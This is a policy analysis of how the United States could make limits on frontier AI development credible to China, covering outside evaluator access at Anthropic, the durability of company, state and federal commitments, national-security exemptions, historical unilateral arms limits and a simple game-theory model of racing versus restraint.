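On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that six employees of METR, an outside evaluator, now have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. METR may publish what it finds about risks, incidents and the company's practices. Anthropic can't veto publication, but it can remove information in a few narrow categories, and METR may say publicly whether it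 thinks a removal was justified.

According to The Indian Express, Amodei wants such evaluators to check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company does what it claims. They could be especially useful for checking a waiting period, because someone with access to internal systems and staff could find out whether researchers had used a new model too early, which satellites could not show.

METR cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the models' architecture, and a Chinese official would notice these limits. If architecture includes the number of weights, METR could not check a compute cap with the usual rule of six operations per weight for every token, and would have to use records of chip use. Anthropic also chose its own evaluator. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) ("Anthropic grants an NGO employee access") reports that the company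 says a good evaluator must have expertise, independence, sufficient access and freedom to publish. METR may well meet all four conditions, but Beijing would have to rely on Anthropic's and METR's own statements that it does.

Anthropic could end METR's access at any time. The arrangement differs in this way from bank supervision, to which Anthropic compares it, because bank examiners work for the state and a bank can't send them away. Reuters reported earlier the same week that both Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish.

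METR's reports would be useful evidence for someone who already trusted American institutions. But a Chinese official who thinks Washington directs American technology companies would have little reason to believe that an American nonprofit like METR is independent.

Putting Chinese inspectors inside the companies would require changes in American policy. In June, the government barred all foreign nationals from Anthropic's two newest models. Ferren's *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War—to Itself* describes the episode as part of an erratic approach to risk. The government withdrew the order, but would presumably be even less willing to admit inspectors sent by Beijing. An inspector who understood a frontier training run well enough to check it would also learn techniques that Chinese developers want.

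A more realistic arrangement might use inspectors from countries that both governments accept, and equipment that engineers from both sides have examined. The equipment would check only narrow facts, such as whether a training run had exceeded the cap, without revealing how the developer trained the model. The companies could not choose the inspectors, who would need the right to report to both governments. The United States would almost certainly demand the same access in China.

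The broadcaster asked for less than this in its post. It said the United States should investigate its own companies, publish the rules for what it called their "identification mechanisms" and submit these to third-party audits. The Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democratic Party, thinks the United States has already met most of this demand, because state attorneys general are investigating OpenAI and Illinois will require audits.

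The Illinois audits don't begin until 2028, and the think tank describes the federal government's current arrangement as a "secret, de facto licensing system" for frontier models. Whatever that system requires, Chinese analysts can't treat rules they have never seen as evidence of restraint. Publishing the rules would be an easy first step.

### How each kind of commitment could end

Even a limit that China could verify would reassure it only while the limit lasted, and American governments and companies have recently dropped several AI commitments.

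Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties stronger models to stronger safeguards, shows how this happens at a company. In the first version, from September 2023, Anthropic promised to define its fourth safety level, and the tests that would warn of it, before training a model at the third level. In May 2025 it released a model under third-level protections without having set out those tests in detail. When Obsolete asked about the promise for its article *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, a spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated".

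In February 2026 Anthropic went further and dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. That may be reasonable for a company with fast rivals, but it means the promise would lapse just as a Chinese developer caught up. Anthropic's delay of its next model in November shows that the company will still hold back when it chooses to.

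The White House accord of September 2026 covers more companies but does not bind them more tightly. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed it and agreed to independent evaluations, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding".

A president can revoke an executive order at any time, including one signed by a predecessor. Biden's AI order, which required developers to report the largest training runs, lasted less than fifteen months. Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

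State laws are harder to repeal, though they can change under federal pressure. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024, and both xAI and the Justice Department sued over it. The state replaced it with a weaker law in May 2026, before any court had ruled, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

| Form of limit | Who can end it | Recent example |
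|---|---|---|
| Company policy | The company | Anthropic drops its pause pledge, February 2026 |
| White House accord | Any company that signed, for its own part | None yet |
| Executive order | The president, alone | Trump revokes Biden's order, January 2025 |
| State law | The state, or Congress by overriding it | Colorado replaces its AI law, May 2026 |
| Federal statute | Congress and the president together, though a president may decline to enforce it | Trump suspends the TikTok ban, 2025 |
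| Treaty | Usually the president, after giving notice | Trump leaves the INF Treaty, 2019 |

A federal statute is the hardest of these to repeal. Repealing one, like passing one, normally takes 60 of the Senate's 100 votes, and the president must sign the bill unless two thirds of both chambers vote to override a veto.

Enforcement is a weaker point, as Chinese officials know from experience. In 2024 Congress ordered the Chinese company ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business or lose access to the American market. The Supreme Court upheld the law, but Trump told officials not to enforce it and repeatedly extended the delay over about a year. Although China welcomed that leniency, a president could suspend a limit on American developers in the same way.

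A statute could make this harder by letting state attorneys general or private citizens sue a developer that broke the limit, so that enforcement would not depend on the president. It could also set the initial thresholds and allow an agency to tighten them but not relax them.

A treaty might reassure China less than a statute. Joining a treaty takes a two-thirds vote in the Senate, but presidents have withdrawn from treaties without asking Congress. A treaty that Congress had also written into domestic law would offer the best protection, because a president who withdrew from it would still be bound by the statute.

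None of this removes the type-shift problem, in which a less friendly government replaces the one that made the promise. But the form of the limit determines how much the new government would have to do to end it.

### What state laws already require

Three large states already have laws for frontier developers. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026 to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. The largest of these companies must publish and follow a safety framework and report serious incidents to the state, or face fines of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act imposes broadly similar duties from January 2027. The Illinois law takes effect the same month and adds a requirement for independent audits from January 2028.

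The three mostly require disclosure and, in Illinois, audits. None caps training compute, requires a waiting period, or lets the state stop a developer from training a more capable model. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature first passed would have prohibited companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but that clause was dropped in negotiations with the governor.

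California's SB 53 makes a company's promises enforceable in court, but the company writes those promises and can revise them if it publishes its reasons. Zvi notes that Anthropic wrote a separate framework to comply with the law and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy. A company can therefore promise less in the document that the state enforces than in the one it shows the public.

These laws are most useful to China as sources of information. If Congress ever passed a real limit, incident reports and audits would help outsiders judge whether developers were complying with it. The laws burden developers too little to be much evidence of American motives.

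### The fight over preemption

The federal government might stop the states from going further. Under preemption, a valid federal law overrides state laws that conflict with it, and Congress can bar states from regulating a subject at all. Technology companies have argued for a single national standard, partly because different rules in different states raise their costs.

Congress has so far refused to block state AI laws without replacing them with federal rules. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and he made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In July 2026 the Federal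 Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed statement that federal rules already override some state AI laws. Alan Butler, who runs the privacy group EPIC, argues that neither the president nor the commission has the power to do this.

The administration can also discourage a state before it acts. In February 2026 the White House told Utah's Senate leader that it was "categorically opposed" to a bill requiring frontier developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent, but it died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Its Republican sponsor, Doug Fiefia, plans to bring it back. Chinese officials could reasonably doubt that a government that opposed a disclosure rule in Utah would enforce a cap on computing power.

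The original version of the FRONTIER Act, the leading bill in the House, would have stopped states from imposing new duties on developers for risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. In November, the bill's Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, proposed making the federal law a minimum standard instead, which would override weaker state rules but let states keep stricter ones.

Limits on American developers would be more durable if federal law set a floor and let states add their own. If California and New York did so, a president who wanted to free the developers would have to defeat three sets of limits, whereas under a single national standard he would need to repeal or ignore only one.

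### The Congress of January 2027

Democrats won both chambers in November's midterm elections. They will have at least 259 seats in the House, against 173 for the Republicans, and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). More than half of the voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidate.

With these numbers, Democrats could pass any bill through the House, but they would need four Republican senators to reach 60 votes. If Trump vetoed the bill, they would need 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives to override him. They are unlikely to get those votes for a strict limit on training, since Trump and the Republican Speaker, Mike Johnson, have both said that a slowdown could help China.

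Trump might still sign something milder. His administration moved from deregulation to a secret licensing system within months, after Anthropic's Mythos model showed how dangerous AI had become in cyberattacks. A bipartisan House caucus on AI safety already has more than two dozen members. Another serious incident could change more minds, as the attack on Hugging Face did.

But the bill most likely to advance would not limit development. Trahan's new version of the FRONTIER Act would add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement, but developers could continue that work as long as they reported it. Her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, has not yet agreed to the changes. Democrats also have to settle which committees will handle AI, and some incoming chairs are resisting a special panel that would take over part of their jurisdiction.

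New restrictions on China have much better prospects. Both parties want to add chip controls to the defence bill that Congress passes every year. One proposal, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would permanently ban selling the most advanced chips to China or giving it remote access to them. If it passed, American restrictions on China would be permanent law, while American developers' restraint would remain largely voluntary. Chinese analysts would have good reason to conclude that containment was the more durable policy.

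### National-security exemptions

If Congress passed a binding limit, it would probably exempt some government work. The European Union's AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, and Congress would face strong pressure from the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to include a similar exemption.

Such an exemption would worry China more than almost any other part of the law. When Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the best human Go players, Chinese military researchers described the company's abilities as an extension of American state power, according to research that Patell and Guest cite. AI companies' ties to the US government have since grown closer. In 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. If a company had to stop training for its customers but could continue for the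 Pentagon, China would face the same danger as before and know less about it.

A military exemption would leave a limit intact if it only let the armed forces use models that developers had trained within the limit, but it would defeat the limit's purpose if it let them commission more powerful models. Congress could also exempt a fixed amount of computing power. Under a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP, exempting 1,000 H100s would be nearly harmless, because they would need about eight years to reach the cap. The same chips would reach MIRI's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP in a month.

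China would then have to check that the exempt computing was that small. Barnett expects governments to resist opening military data centres and classified research programmes to inspectors. Even if no secret programme existed, the United States would still have to prove that to China.

A secret project's staff might reveal it sooner than its buildings would. Barnett points out that few researchers can advance the frontier, so a government would find it hard to recruit them without anyone noticing. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov guessed that the Americans were working on an atomic bomb because their leading physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. A halt in publishing would be a less useful clue today, because AI companies already keep much of their best work secret, and there would be no such clue if AI systems could do the research.

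Officials who enforce the law might also grant exemptions informally. Freedom Bunker reports that Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, objected that Amodei's essay doesn't address how to control the regulators who could stop a developer. He was worried about power at home, but a Chinese analyst could raise the same objection. An agency that answered to the president could approve a model because the Pentagon wanted it, then classify the reasons. The law could require the agency to publish every waiver and the amount of computing it allowed, even if the purpose stayed secret.

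## What happened when the United States limited its own weapons first?

The United States has given up a weapon, or the right to test one, several times before its main rivals agreed to do the same. It renounced biological weapons in 1969, withdrew most of its short-range nuclear weapons in 1991, restricted nuclear testing by law in 1992 and promised in 2022 not to destroy satellites in missile tests. The Soviet Union matched the 1991 withdrawals within days, but it responded to the 1969 renunciation by secretly building more biological weapons. China kept testing nuclear weapons for almost four years after the 1992 law and voted against the satellite pledge at the United Nations.

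### Biological weapons, 1969

On 25 November 1969, President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up all biological weapons, including those meant only to incapacitate (Nixon 1969, *Remarks Announcing Decisions on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs*). He limited future biological work to defence, such as immunization, and told the Pentagon to recommend how to dispose of its stocks. He also backed a British draft treaty that until then only Canada had supported. He kept chemical weapons but promised not to use them first.

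Nixon's reasoning resembled today's warnings about AI. He said biological weapons had "massive, unpredictable, and potentially uncontrollable consequences" and might cause global epidemics. These dangers were a reason to give up the weapons whatever the Soviet Union did.

No law bound Nixon to the limits he ordered in *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), and a later president could have reversed them with another memorandum. State Department historians call the decision unilateral and say it was meant to prepare for Senate approval of the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which outlaws the use of chemical and biological weapons in war. The Senate approved the protocol five years later. Meanwhile, the British draft became the Biological Weapons Convention, which countries began to sign in April 1972. The convention prohibits its members from developing, making or keeping biological weapons,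 but it has no inspectors.

According to Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare*, Nixon ended a working biological weapons programme just as 25 years of effort had paid off, and the United States destroyed its whole stockpile over the next three years, though slides from CISSM (2013), a research centre at the University of Maryland, give mid-1971 as the completion date. But the country gave up little security, because it could still deter an attack with nuclear weapons. A worldwide ban would also make it harder for poorer countries to acquire a cheap weapon of mass destruction, so even an American government that cared only about its own superiority might have wanted one.

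The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention but expanded its own programme. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, dates the decision to expand to between 1969 and 1971. Soviet scientists had worked on naturally occurring germs since the late 1920s. They now tried to make deadlier ones through genetic engineering, much of it at Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation. The Ferment project was for weapons against people, and the Ekology project was for weapons against animals and plants. Hoffman (2010), in *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990*, writes that a factory at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan was ready to make tons of anthrax if ordered to. President Boris Yeltsin of Russia admitted in 1992 that the programme had violated the convention.

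### Did Soviet officials think Nixon was lying?

One explanation is that Soviet leaders never believed the Americans had stopped. There is some evidence for this. In the late 1960s the US government ran a deception campaign that falsely implied it had a clandestine biological weapons programme. It passed some of the false information through Dmitri Polyakov, a Soviet military intelligence officer who was secretly working for the FBI and the CIA. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* quotes Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, who wrote a long history of the Soviet programme, calling the campaign "a horrendous mistake by the United States". They think it may have reinforced an existing Soviet belief that the American programme had continued.

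Ken Alibek, who was a senior official in the Soviet programme at Biopreparat and later moved to the United States, wrote that he and his colleagues had also not believed Nixon's announcement. The United States had stopped its weapons work about twenty years earlier, but Alibek was convinced only in December 1991, when he visited the former American weapons sites with a Soviet delegation and saw that the work had ended.

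Alibek joined the programme in the mid-1970s, however, so he can't tell us why Soviet leaders decided to expand it, and most of his colleagues can't either. Zilinskas points out that even Biopreparat's managers lacked the clearance to know about top-level decisions, and that all the Soviet documents on the offensive programme from that time remain classified. If Soviet leaders made the decision early in 1969, it can't have been a reaction to Nixon's announcement, which came later.

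Public accusations don't settle the matter either. The Soviet Union, China and North Korea had accused the United States of waging germ warfare in Korea. According to CISSM's slides, internal Soviet documents from 1953 show that the charges were fraudulent, so officials who accused the Americans in public might have known that the charges were false.

The Soviet Union also had motives unrelated to American honesty. Soviet biology had fallen far behind, and Zilinskas describes how scientists played "the military card" to get genetic engineering into the country's laboratories. He also examines Soviet fears about the wider world and how the Soviet military acquired its weapons. Disbelief was probably one of several influences, and nobody can yet say how important it was.

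Convincing the Soviet leaders that Nixon was sincere might not have stopped them from developing biological weapons. If they had been certain, they would have known that a secret programme would make them the only superpower with such weapons. A government that values superiority may be more tempted to arm in secret when it believes its rival's restraint is sincere.

### Nuclear withdrawals, 1991

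President George H. W. Bush got a much better response. On 27 September 1991 he announced that the United States would withdraw and destroy its nuclear artillery shells and the warheads of its short-range ground-launched missiles. It would also remove short-range nuclear weapons from its surface ships and attack submarines, and end the round-the-clock alert of its bombers. Eight days later, Soviet President Mikhail Gorbachev promised similar cuts and added a one-year halt to nuclear testing.

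The two leaders did all this without a treaty or a statute. Sokov and Potter (2018), in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives 1991-92*, consider it the best example of nuclear cuts that leaders can make without asking their legislatures. The informality probably helped, because the Soviet Union would dissolve in less than three months and a treaty would have taken far longer to draft.

Bush gave up short-range nuclear weapons that his armed forces hardly needed any more. The Los Angeles Times' *Bush Acted to Help Gorbachev Control A-Arms* noted at the time that sophisticated conventional explosives could do almost everything these weapons had been meant to do. The Soviet Union's thousands of nuclear shells were a bigger problem. After the failed coup of August 1991, American officials worried that the Soviet government was losing control of its troops, and one called the shells "a potential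 disaster waiting to happen".

Gorbachev had been urging many of these measures for years, so he didn't need to trust Bush to see their value. His defence minister had proposed a ban on short-range nuclear weapons to the American secretary of state that month. Bush could therefore be fairly confident of a reply when he spoke, although Gorbachev's first public comments were cautious.

The two countries did not agree on inspections or a common count of warheads, so neither could properly check the other. American officials later complained that Russia had not completed all the cuts it had promised. Still, both countries got rid of thousands of weapons. Apparently, leaders who both want the same weapons gone can accept a lot of uncertainty about each other's compliance.

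### The nuclear testing law of 1992

Gorbachev's halt to testing put pressure on Congress to respond, and France suspended its tests in April 1992. Russia and France had therefore both stopped before the United States did. China had not committed to stop.

Members of Congress disagreed about what should happen if another country tested. The condition changed as the bill advanced:

| Version | Limit on American tests | Effect of a foreign test |
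|---|---|---|
| House amendment, June 1992 | None for one year | The limit ends if a former Soviet republic tests |
| Senate amendment as introduced, 3 August 1992 | None before July 1993, at most 15 by September 1996, none after that | No effect |
| Senate amendment as its supporters described it | The same | The final ban ends if the Commonwealth of Independent States, the loose successor to the Soviet Union, tests |
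| The law as enacted | The same | The final ban ends if any foreign state tests after 30 September 1996 |

The House passed its amendment 237 to 167, according to the League of Conservation Voters' *Nuclear Weapons Testing Moratorium*. The Senate voted 68 to 26, according to the group's *Nuclear Testing Ban*. In October 1992, Bush signed the spending act that contained the restrictions, although he disliked them.

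The final clause prohibits underground tests after 30 September 1996 "unless a foreign state conducts a nuclear test after this date". If one does, "the prohibition on United States nuclear testing is lifted". The wording is still in the U.S. Code's *Testing of nuclear weapons* section. Lifting the ban requires no presidential certification or vote in Congress, and it doesn't depend on which country tests, how large the explosion is, or whether the test gives that country any advantage over the United States.

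The rules before that date were more complicated. Under the text that Senator Mark Hatfield introduced, printed in the Congressional Record, the president could resume testing from July 1993, but first had to send Congress a report on the planned tests and wait 90 days, during which Congress could pass a resolution to stop him. Each report could cover no more than five tests, and nearly all had to involve warheads with newly installed safety features, such as explosives that are very hard to set off by accident. One test per report could check whether a weapon still worked, if the president certified that this was vital, and Britain could use one of the five.

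The law also required a plan for a worldwide test ban by 30 September 1996. Congress had in effect given diplomats four years to get other countries to accept the same limit as the United States, which would stop testing on that date even if they failed.

### What the law cost, and whether China could check it

Opponents said the limit would make American weapons less safe. Senator J. Bennett Johnston of Louisiana told the Senate that most of the country's warheads lacked modern safety features. He submitted summaries of 32 accidents, including crashes in which a bomb's conventional explosives had gone off. None had caused a nuclear explosion, though accidents in Spain and Greenland had spread radioactive material widely. Supporters replied that the government could save more lives by spending the money on reducing exposure to lead and benzene.

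The law did very little to weaken the United States in its competition with China. By the end of 1992 the United States had carried out more than 1,000 nuclear tests and China fewer than 40. If both had stopped then, American designers would have kept a lead of more than 25 to one in test experience. A Chinese official could reasonably have thought that the moratorium would preserve the American lead, which is also what Chinese officials fear about a slowdown in AI.

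China could check US compliance fairly well. Seismometers in many countries detect underground explosions, although they might miss a very small one. Work at the Nevada test site was also hard to hide from satellites.

### What China did

The last American test took place on 23 September 1992. China tested two days later, and again in October 1993, after more than 20 countries had urged it not to. The White House (1993) expressed deep regret over the second test and told the Energy Department to prepare to test in 1994, but President Bill Clinton then extended the moratorium. China tested twice in each of the next three years, so it carried out seven tests after the American law took effect. The last was on 29 July 1996. China announced that its own moratorium would begin the following day, and on 24 September both countries signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty.

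The Chinese tests did not trigger the foreign-test clause, because they all came before 30 September 1996. The law's other provisions allowed Clinton 15 tests, but he used none. His own decision kept the United States from testing from July 1993 until the end of September 1996.

India tested in May 1998, which by the plain wording of the clause ended the American prohibition after less than 20 months. India's test had little to do with the United States, and neither Russia nor China had broken its moratorium. Pakistan tested later that month, and North Korea tested six times between 2006 and 2017, but American presidents still chose not to resume testing. When President Trump said in October 2025 that he had ordered nuclear testing "on an equal basis" with other countries, the clause no longer prohibited it.

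In the 67 months between October 1992 and May 1998, the law prohibited American nuclear tests for only about 28 months, the nine after it passed and the 19 before India's test. For the other 39 months, it restricted testing without banning it.

Practical delays would also have slowed an American return to testing. In 1996 some senators worried that a warhead might develop a fault after the ban began, when the law would prohibit a test to fix it. The White House replied, in a letter printed in the Congressional Record, that the Nevada site would need a year or more to prepare for any test, which would give Congress time to change the law. It also warned that an amendment to loosen the ban could derail the treaty talks as they neared success.

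The United States has kept its moratorium on nuclear testing but has not ratified the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which the Senate rejected in October 1999 by 51 votes to 48. China has not ratified it either, and the treaty can't take effect until both do. China had stopped testing three years before the Senate's vote and did not resume after it.

### What moved Beijing?

The American moratorium did not persuade China to stop at once. Alastair Iain Johnston, a political scientist at Harvard who studies Chinese arms control, argues in *Social States* (2008) that Chinese leaders accepted a treaty that limited their weapons more than America's mainly because they did not want the world to blame them for blocking it. He finds little sign that other governments bought or forced their agreement. China particularly valued its standing among developing countries, many of which wanted the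 treaty.

Others emphasize that Chinese weapons designers had finished the work they most needed to do. China was developing smaller warheads for a new generation of missiles, and it tested more often as the treaty approached. Both explanations could be true, since international pressure may have set a deadline and the designers may have used the time that remained. In October 1993 China had called for a treaty by 1996 and said it would stop testing once the ban took effect.

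Neither explanation requires Chinese leaders to have believed that the Americans were sincere. American restraint may still have contributed, because other governments could hardly have put so much pressure on China if the United States had been testing too. France resumed testing in 1995 and stopped for good in January 1996, which left China as the only country still testing. If so, American restraint influenced China mostly through other governments, and it took almost four years.

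### The anti-satellite pledge of 2022

In April 2022, Vice President Kamala Harris announced that the United States would no longer carry out destructive tests of direct-ascent anti-satellite missiles, which fly up from Earth to hit a satellite. A hit scatters debris that can damage other countries' satellites for years. The pledge, which no statute backed, applied only to destructive tests, so the United States could still develop and build such missiles, test them without hitting anything, and fire them in a war.

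The United States had already shown that it could destroy satellites, so it gave up little. It hit one of its own in 1985 and another in 2008, when American officials said they were protecting people on the ground from the satellite's toxic fuel. A Chinese expert interviewed for *Direct-Ascent Anti-Satellite Missile Tests* (Sooi, 2023) objected that the Americans had never admitted the 2008 strike was a test and could do the same thing again under another name. China destroyed one of its own satellites in 2007, India did so in 2019, and Russia in 2021.

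On 7 December 2022 the UN General Assembly voted 155 to 9, with 9 abstentions, for a resolution calling on every country to make the same commitment (*Destructive direct-ascent anti-satellite missile testing*, 2022). SpacePolicyOnline's *U.N. Approves Resolution Not to Conduct Destructive ASAT Tests* reports that China and Russia voted against it and India abstained. Of the four countries that had destroyed satellites with such missiles, only the United States voted in favor. *UN First Committee Calls for ASAT Test Ban* (Foye and Rosa Hernández, 2022) notes that the resolution is not legally binding, but Harris said it helped to establish an international norm, according to SpaceNews.

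Chinese diplomats gave several reasons for their vote, and Sooi's interview adds some that they didn't state at the United Nations:

| Reason | Who gave it | How well it holds up |
|---|---|---|
| The pledge is voluntary, and only a legally binding agreement can prevent an arms race in space | Chinese diplomats | It fits China's long support for a space weapons treaty |
| The pledge leaves out the development, production, deployment and use of the missiles | Chinese diplomats | True, but France says the draft treaty that China prefers doesn't cover missiles fired from the ground either |
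| The United States wants military superiority "under the pretext of arms control" | Chinese diplomats | Possible, since the pledge cost the Americans little |
| China wants to keep the option of a test as a deterrent | The Chinese expert | Plausible, and it would apply to a binding ban too |
| It is very hard for China to support any American initiative, and vice versa | The Chinese expert | A foreign diplomat also told Sooi that China's reasons were mainly political |

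China's representatives called the "motives and sincerity" of the initiative "dubious", partly because the United States kept avoiding a binding agreement. They meant a treaty that would bind every country. An act of Congress could not do that, so their complaint doesn't show that they would have trusted a binding American limit more. The Chinese expert doubted even a treaty, because a country whose survival was at stake might use the missiles regardless of what it had signed.

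In October 2022, China joined Russia and several other countries in a statement that called the pledge "a step in the right direction" but insufficient. The expert also said that opposing the resolution did not mean China planned another test. China has conducted no publicly known destructive test since 2007, and other countries could detect one from its debris. But China had already gone 15 years without such a test when Harris announced the pledge, so the pledge can't be why it stopped.

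The pledge won more support elsewhere, and by October 2023, 37 countries had made the same commitment, although most had no such missiles to test. An official from South Africa, which had not joined, told Sooi there was a sense that developed countries reach a milestone and then tell others not to. China makes a similar complaint about AI, but South Africa is not a rival of the United States.

### Comparing the four cases

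| Limit | What the United States gave up | Did law bind it? | Cost to the United States | Could the rival check? | What the rival did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons, 1969 | Its stocks and offensive programme | At first only a presidential order, then a treaty | A successful programme, but little security | Hardly; defensive research continued | The Soviet Union signed the treaty and secretly expanded its programme |
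| Nuclear withdrawals, 1991 | Most short-range nuclear weapons | No | Small; conventional weapons could do most of the work | Only in part | The Soviet Union promised similar cuts in eight days |
| Nuclear tests, 1992 | Up to 15 tests the law allowed, and all later ones | Yes, for some of the period | Less certainty about warheads, but no lost lead | Mostly, with seismometers | China tested seven more times, then stopped and signed the treaty |
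| Anti-satellite tests, 2022 | Destructive tests of one kind of missile | No | Very small; it had already tested | Yes, from debris | China voted against the resolution and made no pledge |

Unlike China, Russia had stopped nuclear testing before the American law, and it did not resume when its one-year moratorium expired. Bush's withdrawals and Gorbachev's reply had helped start this sequence of limits on testing, so the 1991 and 1992 cases are not fully independent.

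Making the limits legally binding had no obvious effect on how rivals responded. The Soviet Union's quickest and fullest response came after measures that Bush could have reversed the next day, while China kept testing for nearly four years after Congress passed a statute. Whether the rival wanted the same outcome seems to have mattered more. Gorbachev had asked for much of what Bush offered, whereas China still had warheads to test in 1992.

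These cases do not show that law is useless, because no American statute completely prohibited something that China badly wanted the United States to give up. A government determined to stay ahead could have accepted all four limits, so none was strong evidence of sincerity. Only the biological renunciation let a rival pull far ahead in the thing given up, and the American nuclear arsenal made that risk tolerable. None of the four limits required the United States to give up a lead that mattered to it, as the strictest limits on AI would.

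### What four cases cannot prove

These four episodes are remembered because something dramatic followed or failed to follow, so the list leaves out any American limit that both sides forgot. Even if historians had drawn them at random, four cases are too few to show much about how often restraint works. If only the Soviet reply of 1991 counts as a match, the success rate is one in four, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 80% (the 95% confidence interval). The observed rate also depends on how a match is defined, since counting China's moratorium of 1996 as a delayed match would double it.

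Nobody can know what the Soviet Union would have done if the United States had not acted first. It might have expanded its biological weapons programme even if Nixon had kept the American one, and Gorbachev might have withdrawn his nuclear artillery shells anyway for the Soviet Union's own safety.

American officials have also been suspicious when a rival showed restraint first. In August 1985 Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests unilaterally and invited the United States to join him. The Reagan administration dismissed this as propaganda, pointed out that the Soviets had just completed a series of tests, and kept testing. Gorbachev ended the moratorium after about 18 months. Chinese officials reacted to American restraint in much the same way in 2022.

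### Where AI differs

The American government owned the weapons it gave up. Nixon could order officials to destroy biological weapons, and no shareholder lost money. Private companies build frontier AI, so the government would have to restrict people who can sue it, lobby against it and fund its political opponents. The cost would also fall mainly on those companies, not on the government whose motives China doubts.

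Commercial value also makes a limit harder to keep. Nuclear artillery shells had no market, so nobody pressed Bush's successors to bring them back. A developer that had stopped training could expect new customers as soon as the limit ended. It could also restart far more quickly than the Nevada test site, because it would still have its chips.

AI training runs are also hard to count, because they leave nothing like the tremor of a nuclear test or the debris of a destroyed satellite. Biological weapons are the closest to AI of the four cases, because small laboratories can develop them and defensive research uses many of the same methods as offensive research. AI safety research has the same problem.

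In that same case, the Soviet Union cheated for two decades. Tens of thousands of people worked in its programme, yet Western governments learned many of the details only after a leading scientist defected to Britain in 1989. Even then, according to History News Network (2010), Soviet leaders rebuffed Western protests and debated how to keep up the deception. Americans who wanted China to match a limit on AI would have to worry about being deceived in the same way, while trying to convince China that they were not hiding anything themselves.

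## Should American limits depend on what China does?

A member of Congress who feared that China would cheat, as the Soviet Union did, might still vote to limit American developers if the limit would end when China failed to match it. Legislators could choose from three basic designs. A unilateral limit would bind American developers whatever China did. A conditional promise would commit the United States to limit its developers once China had limited its own. A provisional limit would begin unilaterally but lapse on a fixed date unless China had matched it by then.

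The best choice depends largely on what China would gain by racing while American developers held back.

### The game with numbers

Suppose each country either limits its frontier developers or races. The table uses illustrative numbers to show what China gets in each case. The United States faces the same choice.

| | The United States limits | The United States races |
|---|---|---|
| China limits | 3 | 0 |
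| China races | 2 or 4 | 1 |

Let *p* be the chance, in Chinese leaders' eyes, that the United States will really hold back. Limiting then earns China 3*p* on average. If racing against a restrained rival pays 2, racing earns 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. China does better to limit when

3*p* > 1 + *p*, which means *p* > 50%.

Game theorists call this a stag hunt. Hunters can catch a stag together, but each will settle for a hare if he doubts the others. A signal can change what Chinese leaders choose. If they thought American restraint 20% likely, they would expect a payoff of 0.6 from limiting and 1.2 from racing, so they would race. If an American limit that required real sacrifice raised their estimate to 60%, they would expect 1.8 from limiting and 1.6 from racing, so they would limit.

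If racing against a restrained rival has a payoff of 4, the expected payoff from racing is 4*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 3*p*, which is always 1 more than the expected payoff from limiting. China then races even if it is certain of American good faith, and only enforcement can change its decision. This is the prisoner's dilemma, which Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied to the AI companies.

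Enforcement could simply mean that the United States starts racing again when it discovers cheating. In monthly payoffs, China would gain 1 for each month it raced unnoticed and lose 2 for each month after the United States responded. China would therefore come out ahead from a year of secret racing unless at least six months of renewed competition followed. If a year's head start in recursive self-improvement decided the contest, the American response would come too late to deter cheating.

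A mutual limit might also be worth less than 3 to China if it froze China in second place. Call its value *m*, and call the payoff from racing against a restrained rival *t*. As long as *m* is greater than *t*, China should limit when

*p* > 1/(*m* − *t* + 1).

With *t* at 2, lowering *m* from 3 to 2.5 raises the required belief from 50% to 67%. At *m* = 2, no level of belief is enough. Tighter chip controls would probably lower *m*, so Amodei's plan to combine them with a slowdown could leave China with no reason to join the slowdown, even if it were certain he was sincere.

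### Which game is China playing?

China's present behaviour doesn't settle this question. If the two countries are in a stag hunt, both would prefer mutual restraint, but each will race as long as it expects the other to. American officials expect China to race. "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," Bessent said on 8 September, according to the Center for American Progress.

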